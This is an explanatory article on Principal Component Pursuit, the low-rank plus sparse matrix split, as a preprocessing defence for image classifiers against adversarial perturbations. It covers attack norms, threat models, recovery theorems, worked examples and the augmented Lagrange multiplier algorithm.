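# Principal Component Pursuit as a defence against adversarial images

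## Adversarial images and the matrix ideas behind the defence

Principal Component Pursuit (PCP) is a convex optimisation method that writes a matrix as the sum of a low-rank matrix, which can be built from a few row and column patterns, and a sparse matrix, whose entries are mostly zero. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009) presented it in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* as a way to recover orderly data from a table in which some entries are badly wrong. A greyscale photograph is also a table of numbers, which suggests a way to defend image classifiers against deliberately altered pictures. The defence splits the picture with PCP, discards the low-rank part and gives the classifier only the sparse part, in the hope that this removes the alteration.

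### Adversarial perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In an 8-bit greyscale image, each pixel is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 per pixel lets an attacker move each pixel up or down by at most eight levels, so a pixel at 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker can change every pixel at once, choosing the direction separately for each, and a person will see little or no difference. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made Inception v3, a photograph classifier, give wrong answers by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which moves it by at most one level.

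*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to explain why such tiny changes matter. This kind of classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε. If the image has n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. With ε = 8/255 and m = 0.05, the score rises by about 1.6 for a 32 by 32 image and about 79 for a 224 by 224 image, even though the change to each pixel is no larger. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

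The size of a perturbation depends on the norm that measures it, and Carlini and Wagner describe three in common use:

- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel.
- The l2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The l0 norm counts the pixels that changed at all.

Two changes to an image can have nearly the same l2 norm but very different sparsity, which matters for a method that separates images into low-rank and sparse parts. In a 32-by-32 greyscale image, shifting all 1,024 pixels by 8/255 gives an l-infinity norm of 0.031, an l2 norm of 1.004 and an l0 norm of 1,024. Turning one black pixel white, the sparsest possible change, gives exactly 1 for all three norms.

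Most results in this field use the l-infinity norm. The usual test for this norm uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a budget of 8/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) traces this convention to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017).

### How attacks work and what the attacker knows

Two attacks recur throughout the literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, computes how the classifier's loss J (its measure of error) responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

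x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. After each step, it moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the edge.

The extra steps make the attack more effective. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network after adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images with their correct labels. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of inputs it classified correctly under a stated attack and budget, was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. A robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the attack is named.

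Researchers now often report results under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, re-tested 49 defences and got lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one. A preprocessing defence has to compete with adversarially trained models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected AutoAttack results for 98 such models on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Their mean robust accuracy was 53.44%, and the best model reached 75.28%, with 93.6% on clean images.

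FGSM and PGD both need gradients, which an attacker can compute only with access to the system's workings. The attacker's knowledge therefore matters as much as the perturbation budget, and for a defence that preprocesses the image, there are three cases to distinguish.

An attacker may see only the classifier's outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies this as a black-box attack. Some of these attacks use the classifier's confidence scores, and others use only the predicted label. Recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a substitute model and compute a perturbation against that, because perturbations often carry over from one model to another.

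An attacker may also know the classifier completely but not know that the image is processed before classification. The perturbation is then optimised against the classifier alone, not the defended system. Many defences look good against this attacker, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, see no justification for studying it and treat a defence's success against it as an absolute minimum.

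Finally, in an adaptive attack, the attacker knows both the classifier and the preprocessing, and designs the perturbation to survive the preprocessing. Carlini and colleagues insist on testing defences against such attacks because nobody can reasonably expect to keep a defence's algorithm secret, a principle cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. PCP is especially exposed because it has no random element and its one adjustable weight usually depends only on the dimensions of the image, so anyone who knows that a system uses PCP can run the identical split on their own computer. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks have circumvented other input transformations that had looked robust.

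### Transforming the image before classification

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) divides defences into two families. The first changes the network's training or design, and adversarial training is the main example. The second leaves the network unchanged and either detects altered images or cleans them. PCP is one of the cleaning methods.

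Cleaning steps are practical because they can sit in front of almost any classifier with no need to retrain it, as *Fragile by Design* (2025) points out. The simpler ones reduce the number of brightness levels or apply JPEG compression. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) describes a more elaborate one, which rebuilds the picture from small patches in a database of clean images, choosing at random among the closest matches. The final image therefore contains no pixel the attacker touched. PCP can't exclude the attacker's pixels in this way, because it derives both of its parts from the altered image alone.

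Some defences combine the two families by transforming images and also retraining the classifier on the transformed images. *TensorShield* (2020) describes an earlier defence, Shield, that compresses each image at several JPEG qualities, picks one of the results at random for each block of 8 by 8 pixels, and also retrains the network on compressed images. TensorShield itself does not retrain the network. When only one of two defences uses retraining, comparing their robust accuracies mixes the effect of the transformation with the effect of retraining.

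### An image as a matrix

A greyscale image of h by w pixels is a matrix with h rows and w columns, where each entry is the brightness of one pixel. For example, the matrix M with rows (5, 2) and (2, 2), in arbitrary units of brightness, is a four-pixel image of a flat grey square with one bright corner.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns among its rows (or, equivalently, its columns). M has rank 2 because neither row is a multiple of the other. If the bright corner had brightness 2 like the other pixels, the second row would repeat the first and the rank would be 1.

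Singular value decomposition (SVD) makes the idea of a pattern exact. It factors any matrix into UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular patterns of length one and Σ holds non-negative weights, the singular values, on its diagonal. The matrix is then a sum of layers, each a column pattern multiplied by a row pattern and scaled by a singular value. M has singular values 6 and 1. Its first layer has rows (4.8, 2.4) and (2.4, 1.2), its second has rows (0.2, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.8), and the two add up to M. The rank of a matrix is the number of nonzero singular values.

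Two sums complete the vocabulary. The nuclear norm adds up the singular values, which for M gives 6 + 1 = 7. The l1 norm adds up the absolute values of all the entries, which gives 5 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11. PCP uses the nuclear norm as a stand-in for rank and the l1 norm as a stand-in for the number of non-zero entries, because both stand-ins are convex and a computer can minimise them reliably. Here are the figures for M and for the two pieces a person would probably see in it:

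| Matrix | Rows | Singular values | Rank | Nuclear norm | l1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image M | (5, 2), (2, 2) | 6, 1 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Flat background | (2, 2), (2, 2) | 4, 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Bright corner | (3, 0), (0, 0) | 3, 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The traditional way to get a low-rank version of M is to keep the layer with the largest singular value and drop the rest. That leaves (4.8, 2.4) and (2.4, 1.2), which is a poor account of a flat background: the bright corner has leaked into all the other pixels. PCP instead looks for matrices L and S that add up to M exactly and make

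nuclear norm of L + λ · (l1 norm of S)

as small as possible. The weight λ (lambda) is usually one over the square root of the longer side, here 1/√2 or about 0.71. Putting all of M into L costs 7. Putting all of it into S costs about 7.8. Splitting it into the flat background and the bright corner costs 4 + 0.71 × 3, or about 6.1, and no other split is cheaper. PCP finds the two pieces exactly in this case, and Candès and colleagues proved that it also does so for large matrices that meet certain conditions. Some conditions are unavoidable, as the last row of the table hints: the bright corner is sparse, but it also has rank 1, so on its own it could pass for either part.

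### Three methods with similar names

PCP shares most of its name with two older techniques, and all three turn up in work on adversarial images.

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA), as it is usually used for defence, needs a collection of images. It flattens each one into a long list of numbers, finds the few directions along which the collection varies most, and describes any new image by its position in the subspace those directions span. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, write this as choosing a matrix W, with perpendicular rows of length one, to maximise the trace of WCWᵀ, where C is the covariance matrix of the training images.

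Sparse PCA has the same goal as PCA but adds a limit on the absolute values in W. Most of the loadings (the weights that say how much each pixel contributes to a component) become zero or close to it, so each component uses only a few pixels. Steunou and colleagues favour this method, but their title is easy to misread. In their work, "sparse" describes the weights used to compute features. They do not split an image into two parts, so their results are not evidence of how a classifier behaves when given the sparse part from PCP.

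PCP, as a defence, takes one image and no training data, and it returns two images of the same size as the original. (Robust PCA, another name in circulation, is the general task of recovering a low-rank matrix from grossly corrupted entries. PCP is one method for it.)

The best-known application of Principal Component Pursuit, splitting surveillance video, can be a misleading guide to how it treats a single photograph. In the video matrix used by Candès and colleagues, each column is an entire frame. The background hardly changes from frame to frame, so the columns nearly repeat and the background has low rank, while people walking past end up in the sparse part. In a single photograph, a column is a vertical strip of pixels. Low rank there means that the strips resemble one another, as they might in a clear sky or a plain wall, but the background of a photograph may not look like that.

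### The defence in four steps

With these terms in place, the defence is short to state:

1. Form the matrix M from the brightness values of the image.
2. Solve the PCP problem for L and S.
3. Discard L.
4. Give S to the classifier.

We can call this sparse-only input. For the four-pixel image, the classifier would receive only a single 3 in one corner and nothing of the grey square. The sparse part of a photograph looks little like a photograph. It is zero wherever L fully accounts for the image and negative wherever the image is darker than L. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs has not been trained on such inputs, so retraining it on sparse parts is an obvious addition to the defence.

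Keeping S can make sense. Candès and colleagues remark that in some applications the sparse part is the one people want. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work for the observation that most images split into a low-rank background and a sparse foreground. If the object to be recognised is in the foreground, S may hold enough information to recognise it.

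Much of the published work instead discards the sparse or high-rank remainder and gives the classifier the low-rank part, a design that can be called low-rank-only input. TensorShield replaces each image with a low-rank approximation, computed by tensor decomposition rather than PCP. *Structure-Preserving Progressive Low-rank Image Completion for Defending Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also bases its defence on a low-rank version of the image. Low-rank-only and sparse-only input rely on opposite assumptions about where the perturbation lies. TensorShield is based on the observation that gradient-based attacks show up in the high-rank components of an image, which a low-rank approximation removes. Sparse-only input can clean an image only if the harmful part of the perturbation ends up in L.

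## The optimisation problem and when it separates the two parts

When the classifier receives only the sparse part S, the optimisation problem that PCP solves determines which features of an image reach it and which are discarded with the low-rank part L. The split isn't always what a person would expect.

### From an intractable problem to PCP

The obvious way to look for a low-rank part and a sparse part is to penalise rank and non-zero pixels directly:

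minimise rank(L) + γ · (number of non-zero entries of S), subject to L + S = M

Each non-zero pixel in S adds γ to the objective, and each unit of rank in L adds 1. With γ = 0.01, raising the rank of L by one therefore lowers the objective if it removes more than 100 non-zero pixels from S.

This problem is very hard to solve. In *On the Complexity of Robust PCA and ℓ1-Norm Low-Rank Matrix Approximation*, Gillis and Vavasis (2015) studied a simplified version in which every entry of M is 0 or 1 and the task is to find the rank-one matrix that disagrees with M in the fewest places. They proved that even this version is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve many problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) still tackle the counting problem in *Robust Principal Component Analysis via ℓ0 Alternating Minimization*. They fix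 a limit on the rank, then alternate between finding the best S for the current L and the best L for the current S. Each step is exact, but the procedure can still end at a split that is not the best overall.

PCP avoids the difficulty by changing what it minimises:

minimise (nuclear norm of L) + λ · (l1 norm of S), subject to L + S = M

Both terms are now convex, which means that the value of each term at a weighted average of two candidates is never more than the same weighted average of its values at the two candidates. Every local minimum of a convex problem is also a global minimum, so an algorithm that only moves downhill can still reach the lowest value. Rank is not convex. Consider two black images of 2 by 2 pixels, one with a white pixel at top left and the other with a white pixel at bottom right. Each has rank 1, but their average has rank 2. The nuclear norm is 1 for all three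 images.

Principal Component Pursuit uses the nuclear norm and the l1 norm because, among convex functions, they stay as close as possible to the counts they replace. If no singular value of a matrix exceeds 1, the sum of its singular values (the nuclear norm) can't exceed the number that are non-zero (the rank). *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (2007) shows that, for such matrices, the nuclear norm is the largest convex function that never exceeds the rank. The l1 norm has the same relation to the number of non-zero entries when no entry exceeds 1 in absolute value.

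Replacing the counts with norms changes the problem. A count treats a faint pixel and a bright one alike, whereas the l1 norm penalises each pixel in proportion to its brightness. The nuclear norm likewise penalises row and column patterns by their strength rather than just counting them.

The constraint L + S = M requires L and S to add up to the exact value of every pixel, and PCP returns such a pair for any image, even pure static. Gillis and Vavasis warn that the answer can be very poor when the input is far from a low-rank matrix plus sparse errors.

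### The exact recovery theorem

Suppose that M really is the sum of a low-rank matrix L₀ and a sparse matrix S₀, and that we see only M. Candès and colleagues proved that PCP recovers both matrices exactly under conditions that are easiest to state for a square n by n matrix. Let L₀ have rank r and singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, and let S₀ have m non-zero entries. The theorem assumes the following:

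- L₀ is incoherent with parameter μ. Every row of U and every row of V has squared length at most μr/n, and no entry of UVᵀ is larger in size than √(μr)/n.
- The rank r is at most ρᵣ · n / (μ (log n)²).
- The number of corruptions m is at most ρₛ · n², and their positions are uniformly random among all sets of m positions.
- The weight λ is 1/√n.

Then, with probability at least 1 − c/n¹⁰ over the random positions, the PCP solution is exactly L = L₀ and S = S₀. The theorem does not give values for the positive constants ρᵣ, ρₛ and c. For a rectangular matrix, λ is one over the square root of the larger dimension, and the other conditions change accordingly.

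Incoherence is the least familiar of these conditions. The squared lengths of the n rows of U add up to r, so their average is r/n, and μ limits how far any row's squared length can exceed that average. A flat grey image has μ = 1, the lowest possible value, because all its rows and columns contribute equally. An image with one white pixel on black has μ = n², because only one row and one column contribute.

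The theorem places no limit on how large the corruptions are, and their signs can follow any fixed pattern. Candès and colleagues tested PCP on random square matrices with 500 to 3,000 rows, a rank equal to 5% of the number of rows, and 10% of the entries corrupted. PCP found the correct rank and number of corruptions every time, with a relative error in L below 10⁻⁵.

The guarantee is much weaker for small images. For a 32 by 32 image, n/(log n)² is about 2.7, so the rank limit is 2.7ρᵣ/μ, compared with 7.6ρᵣ/μ for a 224 by 224 image. If ρᵣ is well below 1, the guarantee may not cover the smaller image even if its background is flat. Wright, Ganesh and colleagues (2009) proved a closely related result in *Robust Principal Component Analysis* and remark that such guarantees hold only for large enough matrices.

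The theorem guarantees that, under its conditions, PCP recovers a particular L₀ and S₀ from their sum. A photograph has no true pair of this kind, and the theorem does not establish whether photographs and perturbations come close to meeting the conditions. The theorem also does not involve a classifier. Even if recovery were exact, S₀ might not contain enough of the object for a classifier to recognise it, and an attacker's changes might end up in L₀. The theorem therefore does not prove that discarding either matrix makes a classifier more robust.

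### What goes wrong without each condition

Without incoherence, the question may have no answer, as with the lone bright corner that could pass for either part.

Incoherence contains two requirements, one on the rows of U and V and one on the entries of UVᵀ. *Incoherence-Optimal Matrix Completion* (2013) shows that they matter for different reasons. If the first fails badly enough, no algorithm can reliably separate the parts, however long it runs, because the matrix doesn't contain the information needed. The second appears to matter because of computing time. A fast separation method that worked without it would also solve the planted clique problem, which is finding a small group of people who all know one another in a large network where the other acquaintances are random. This reasoning depends on the assumption that no fast algorithm can find the group when it is much smaller than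 the square root of the number of people in the network.

Random positions rule out corruptions that form a low-rank pattern. Candès and colleagues give the example of an S₀ that is zero except in its first column, which is the negative of the first column of L₀. The sum M is then a low-rank matrix with an empty first column, and no method could detect that the column had held anything. The random-position condition is also the easiest to violate in practice, because objects, shadows and scratches cover connected groups of pixels. Candès and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover such cases, but they also applied PCP to surveillance video and got visually convincing results, which are encouraging but don't guarantee recovery.

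The limits on rank and on the number of corruptions keep the two parts from being flexible enough to reproduce each other. An n by n matrix of rank r has r(2n − r) degrees of freedom, and a sparse matrix with m nonzero entries in known positions has m. In a 32 by 32 image, which has 1,024 pixels, a low-rank part of rank 16 has 768 degrees of freedom. If more than 256 pixels are corrupted, there are more unknowns than pixels, even when the corrupted positions are known.

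The weight λ must also be in the right range. In an n by n image, if λ is greater than 1, moving a pixel from S to L always lowers the objective, so the entire image ends up in L. If λ is less than 1/n, the entire image ends up in S. The standard choice, 1/√n, is the geometric mean of these limits. For a 16 by 16 image, the limits are 1 and 1/16, and the standard choice is 1/4. Candès and colleagues found it surprising that one value works for every L₀ and S₀ that meets the conditions. Their proof allows a range of values, and they chose a simple one. For practical problems, they treat 1/√n as a rule of thumb and suggest adjusting it slightly. For instance, if S is known to be very sparse, a larger λ lets PCP recover an L of higher rank.

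### Recovery without random positions

Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009), in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*, studied the same convex program in parallel and proved a recovery guarantee that involves no randomness. They first proved a kind of uncertainty principle, that no non-zero matrix can be both very sparse and well spread out in its row and column patterns. The program then recovers the two parts if the low-rank part is spread out enough and the sparse part's non-zero entries aren't concentrated in a few rows or columns.

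In one easily checked version of their condition, PCP recovers both parts exactly for a suitable range of λ if the largest number of non-zero entries in any row or column of S₀, multiplied by the length of the longest row of U or V, is below 1/12.

This condition is very demanding for images. The longest row of U or V is never shorter than √(r/n), so even with a flat background, the image must be more than 144 pixels wide before the condition allows a single corrupted pixel. At 224 by 224, it allows one per row and one per column, or 224 corrupted pixels out of 50,176. Candès and colleagues allow a constant fraction of the image to be corrupted, but only by assuming the corrupted pixels are in random positions. *Robust Matrix Decomposition with Outliers* (2010) doesn't need random positions and can allow a constant fraction of corruptions when the rank is low, but the number it allows is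 smaller by roughly a factor of the rank.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an image can fail all of them and still separate cleanly. For a particular image, it is more useful to check the resulting separation directly.

### A test for the best split

There are infinitely many ways to split M into L and S. A single matrix Y can show that none of them has a lower objective value than a proposed split.

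Y has to meet two limits. Its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value, must be at most 1, and none of its entries can exceed λ in size. Write ⟨Y, M⟩ for the number we get by multiplying Y and M pixel by pixel and adding up the results. The first limit ensures that ⟨Y, L⟩ is never more than the nuclear norm of L, and the second ensures that ⟨Y, S⟩ is never more than λ times the l1 norm of S. For every possible split, therefore,

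⟨Y, M⟩ = ⟨Y, L⟩ + ⟨Y, S⟩ ≤ (nuclear norm of L) + λ · (l1 norm of S)

The left side, ⟨Y, M⟩, doesn't depend on the split, so it is a lower bound on the objective value of every split. If the proposed split's objective value equals ⟨Y, M⟩, that split is optimal. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also give the converse, that a Y of this kind exists whenever a split is optimal.

Y must be a subgradient of both terms. A subgradient extends the idea of slope to points where a function has a corner, as the absolute value does at zero. For the l1 term, Y must be λ where S is positive, −λ where S is negative, and any value from −λ to λ where S is zero. For the nuclear norm, Y must equal UVᵀ + W, where U and V come from the compact singular value decomposition of L, the rows and columns of W are perpendicular to those of L, and W has spectral norm at most 1.

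Splitting the four-pixel image with rows (5, 2) and (2, 2) into a flat background and a bright corner gives an objective value of about 6.12. A matrix Y with rows (0.71, 0.29) and (0.29, 0.71) shows that this split is optimal. Its singular values are 1 and 0.41, and its largest entry is 0.71, which is λ. Because no singular value exceeds 1 and no entry exceeds λ, multiplying Y by the image entry by entry and adding up the results gives a lower bound on the objective for every split. That sum is also 6.12, so no other split has a lower value.

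The test also helps explain why λ should shrink like 1/√n. Wherever S is non-zero, Y has to be λ or −λ. If a fraction ρ of the pixels are corrupted at random positions with random signs, a large matrix with these values there and zeros elsewhere has a spectral norm of about 2λ√(ρn). With λ = 1/√n and a tenth of the pixels corrupted, that is about 0.63, below the limit of 1. If λ shrank more slowly, the norm would eventually exceed 1 as the image grew, unless the other entries of Y could compensate.

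### One bright square

The problem can be solved by hand for a black image of 16 by 16 pixels containing one white square. White has brightness 1 and λ is 1/4. A square with sides of k pixels has rank 1 and a single non-zero singular value, k, so putting it in L adds k to the objective. Putting it in S adds k²/4, because it has k² pixels. The objective is therefore smaller with the square in S when k is below 4, and with the square in L when k is above 4.

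These two options are not the only ones, since PCP could also divide the square between the parts in some complicated way. The matrix Y rules that out:

| Bright region | Cost in L | Cost in S | Spectral norm of Y | Largest entry of Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | All in S |
| 4 by 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | Tie |
| 5 by 5 | 5 | 6.25 | 1 | 0.20 | All in L |
| 4 by 4 with a faint extra row | 4.005 | 4.100 | 1 | 0.2497 | All in L |

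For the 3 by 3 square, let Y be 1/4 on the square and zero elsewhere. Then ⟨Y, M⟩ is 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, which equals the objective value when everything is in S. The spectral norm of Y is 0.75, so any non-zero L has a nuclear norm greater than ⟨Y, L⟩, and putting everything in S is the unique solution.

For the 5 by 5 square, let Y be 1/5 on the square and zero elsewhere. Then ⟨Y, M⟩ is 25 × 1/5 = 5, which is the value of the objective when everything is in L. The entries of Y are below the limit of 1/4, so any non-zero S would raise the objective above 5, and the solution is again unique.

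When the square is 4 by 4, the Y that equals 1/4 on the square reaches both limits, which shows that the objective is at least 4. Putting the whole square in either L or S gives exactly 4, and so does any proportional split, such as 30% of its brightness in L and 70% in S. PCP therefore has infinitely many solutions here, and the one returned depends on the algorithm ("Computing the low-rank and sparse parts").

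Adding a faint row of four pixels, with brightness 0.1, directly below the 4 by 4 square keeps the image at rank 1, because the new row is a dimmer copy of the rows above it. Putting everything in S gives an objective value of 4.1, since the new pixels add to it at the same rate per unit of brightness as the old ones. Putting everything in L gives 2√4.01, or about 4.005, which is lower because the new row repeats a pattern already in L. For Y, we can use UVᵀ, which is about 0.2497 on the square and 0.025 on the faint row. Its spectral norm is 1 and all its entries are below 1/4, so putting everything in L is the only solution. This works however faint the row is, as long as it isn't completely black, so a change too small to see can rule out every split but one.

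If a classifier receives only S, the 3 by 3 square reaches it intact, but the 5 by 5 square is removed, leaving a completely black image. The reverse happens if it receives only the low-rank part. The square's brightness makes no difference, because doubling it doubles both the nuclear norm and the l1 norm. The pixels don't need to be adjacent either, because shuffling the rows and columns of an image leaves both norms unchanged. PCP therefore treats a square scattered this way exactly like a solid one.

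The same arithmetic works for any uniform rectangle on a black n by n image. The rectangle goes to L if it has more than n pixels and to S if it has fewer. On a 224 by 224 image, a 14 by 14 square goes to S and a 15 by 15 square goes to L. A white line one pixel thick, running the full width of the image, has exactly n pixels, so putting it in L or S gives the same objective value.

*Finding Dense Clusters via "Low Rank + Sparse" Decomposition* (Oymak and Hassibi, 2011) derives a similar threshold for a variant of PCP that looks for tightly connected groups in networks. A group appears in the table of connections as a block of ones, whose rows and columns may not be adjacent. If a connection exists with probability p inside the group and q outside it, the analysis requires the group to have more than 1/(λ(p − q)) members. If all connections inside the group exist and none outside it do, p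 − q is 1 and the threshold is 1/λ, the 4-pixel threshold of the example. Missing connections inside the group or extra ones outside it reduce p − q and raise the threshold.

The 5 by 5 square also shows how conservative the recovery theorem is, since PCP puts the whole square in L even though the theorem doesn't cover it. The square's incoherence parameter is (16/5)², or about 10, so the theorem would apply only if ρᵣ were about 5.

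### Stable PCP

Exact recovery depends on M being exactly the sum of a low-rank matrix and a sparse one. Real images also contain sensor noise and slight variations in shading, which affect nearly every pixel by a small amount. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, therefore allow a third component, so that M = L₀ + S₀ + Z₀. The residual Z₀ can be dense but must be small, with an l2 norm of at most δ. The program keeps the same cost and loosens the constraint:

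minimise (nuclear norm of L) + λ · (l1 norm of S), subject to (l2 norm of M − L − S) ≤ δ

A classifier that receives only S now loses the residual as well as L. An adversarial perturbation seems likely to end up in the residual, because it is usually small and spread over the whole image.

The extra freedom can shrink the entries of S. For the earlier 3 by 3 white square, with δ = 0.3, the optimal solution still puts the square in S, but it dims each of the nine pixels from 1 to 0.9 and leaves the missing 0.1 in the residual, which the objective does not penalise. Lyu and colleagues criticise l1 methods for this kind of shrinkage. The criticism fits Stable PCP better than PCP, which has no residual and recovers S₀ without shrinking it whenever the theorem applies.

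Under the same conditions as the exact theorem, with sufficiently small constants, Zhou and colleagues proved that the error in L and S together is at most proportional to nδ. More precisely, with high probability,

√(‖L − L₀‖² + ‖S − S₀‖²) ≤ (8√5 · n + √2) · δ

where the double bars stand for the l2 norm. The bound holds for any residual of the permitted size, including one that an attacker designed.

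The bound is far too loose to be useful at the perturbation sizes that matter here. For a 32 by 32 image with every pixel shifted by 8/255, δ is about 1 and the error bound is about 576, while the l2 norm of an all-white image of that size is only 32. To bring the bound down to a tenth of that norm, the shift would have to be less than a twentieth of one brightness level.

The actual error may be much smaller than the bound of Zhou and colleagues, which grows like σn² for random noise with standard deviation σ in each entry. In *Bridging Convex and Nonconvex Optimization in Robust PCA*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2020) call the earlier stability analysis highly suboptimal. They ran simulations on a closely related program that penalises the residual instead of limiting its size, with about 10% of the entries corrupted. The error in L grew only like σ√n, close to the error of a method given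 the corruptions in advance. They also proved a bound of this order for a well-conditioned, incoherent L₀ of constant rank.

Their proof of the better bound assumes a small residual and also that the noise is random, independent from entry to entry and symmetric around zero, and that the large corruptions have random positions and signs. An attacker who follows the gradient chooses all the pixel changes together to mislead the classifier, so only the looser of the two guarantees covers adversarial perturbations.

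## Computing the low-rank and sparse parts

We can split a white square by hand, but a photograph needs an iterative algorithm. When the classifier receives only the sparse part S, seemingly minor technical choices, such as the order of the algorithm's steps, the shape of the matrix and the value of λ, can determine whether an object appears in its input.

### The alternating algorithm

Candès and colleagues solve PCP with the method of augmented Lagrange multipliers, which Lin, Chen and Ma (2010), in *The Augmented Lagrange Multiplier Method for Exact Recovery of Corrupted Low-Rank Matrices*, describe in detail. The method drops the strict requirement that L + S = M and instead minimises an expression that penalises any mismatch:

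(nuclear norm of L) + λ · (l1 norm of S) + ⟨Y, M − L − S⟩ + (β/2) · (l2 norm of M − L − S)²

Y is a matrix of multipliers, one for each pixel, and β is a positive number called the penalty parameter. (Most papers write μ for it, but that letter already stands for incoherence here.) The algorithm starts with S = 0 and Y = 0 and repeats four steps:

1. Set L to M − S + Y/β, with its singular values shrunk by 1/β.
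2. Set S to M − L + Y/β, with its entries shrunk by λ/β.
3. Add β(M − L − S) to Y.
4. Stop if the l2 norm of M − L − S is at most 10⁻⁷ times that of M. Otherwise return to step 1.

The formulas from Lin and colleagues are better to use in a program, because the December 2009 version of the paper by Candès and colleagues misprints the two shrinkage amounts as β and λβ and has the wrong sign for Y in step 1.

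Shrinking a number by a threshold moves it towards zero by that amount, and any number closer to zero than the threshold becomes zero. With a threshold of 1, the entries 5, −1 and 0.5 become 4, 0 and 0. Step 1 shrinks the singular values in the same way and leaves the row and column patterns unchanged. With a threshold of 2, singular values of 10, 3 and 1 become 8, 1 and 0, so the rank falls from 3 to 2. Each shrinkage exactly minimises the expression above when the other matrices are fixed.

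Shrinkage makes S too faint at first, but the multipliers correct this. Step 3 raises Y wherever L + S is still darker than the image, and the next pass adds Y/β before shrinking. At convergence, Y equals λ wherever S is positive, so step 2 adds λ/β and then subtracts it. The final Y is also the matrix used in the test described earlier to prove that the split is optimal.

The four-pixel image with rows (5, 2) and (2, 2) illustrates the correction. With the usual penalty parameter, the threshold is 11 for singular values and about 7.8 for pixels. The image's largest singular value is 6 and its brightest pixel is 5, so L and S are both zero after the first pass. The top-left entry of S, which should reach 3, rises to 1.4 on the second pass and 2.2 on the third, but it is still only about 2.5 on the eighth, when the mismatch is about 4% of the image's l2 norm. A program that stops after a few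 passes to save time would therefore give the classifier a different S from the one PCP defines.

### Starting values and the order of the steps

Candès and colleagues set β to the number of pixels divided by four times the l1 norm of M, and keep it fixed. For an ordinary image, this makes the singular value threshold four times the average brightness.

Lin and colleagues start β at 1.25 divided by the largest singular value of M, and Y as a scaled copy of M instead of zero. They multiply β by 1.6 whenever S has almost stopped changing. They prove that the algorithm converges if β never decreases and the sum of 1/β over all passes is infinite. If the sum is finite, the algorithm can settle at a point that isn't the solution, because L and S move less and less as β grows.

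Some programs instead raise β on a fixed schedule. *Tensor Robust Principal Component Analysis with A New Tensor Nuclear Norm* (2018), which extends PCP to three-dimensional arrays, starts β at 0.001 and increases it by 10% on every pass up to a limit of 10¹⁰. The limit keeps the sum infinite in theory, but β takes about 314 passes to reach it, and by then L and S can barely change.

The order of steps 1 and 2 can affect which solution the algorithm finds, but not whether it converges. Lin and colleagues recommend updating S first, whereas Candès and colleagues update L first. PCP has infinitely many solutions for the black 16 by 16 image with a 4 by 4 white square. If L is updated first, 15/16 of the square's brightness enters L on the first pass and the rest on the second, leaving S empty, so a classifier that sees only S would receive a black image. If S is updated first, the whole square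 ends up in S, and the classifier would receive it intact. Exact ties like this should be rare in photographs.

### Running time

The singular value decomposition in step 1 takes up nearly all the computation in a pass. For an n by n image, the amount of arithmetic it needs grows like n³, so a pass on a 224 by 224 image takes about 343 times as much arithmetic as a pass on a 32 by 32 image. Programs can save time by computing only the singular values above the threshold, but Lin and colleagues found that this often stops being faster when more than a fifth of all the singular values are needed.

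The number of passes depends heavily on the data. On random matrices that fit the theory, Candès and colleagues needed 15 to 17 passes, whether the matrix had 500 rows or 3,000. Their airport surveillance video took 806 passes and about 43 minutes, and a set of 58 photographs of one face took 642 passes and more than 11 minutes. They suggest that real data may deviate slightly from the low-rank-plus-sparse model. A single photograph probably deviates too, so the random matrices are a poor guide to how long a photograph will take.

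Lin and colleagues split a 500 by 500 matrix in 1.72 seconds with 20 decompositions. Scaling by n³ gives roughly 0.15 seconds for a 224 by 224 channel, or about half a second for a colour photograph. If the photograph needs 600 decompositions instead of 20, the estimate rises to 14 seconds. Current hardware is much faster than their workstation, and a 32 by 32 image needs very little arithmetic either way.

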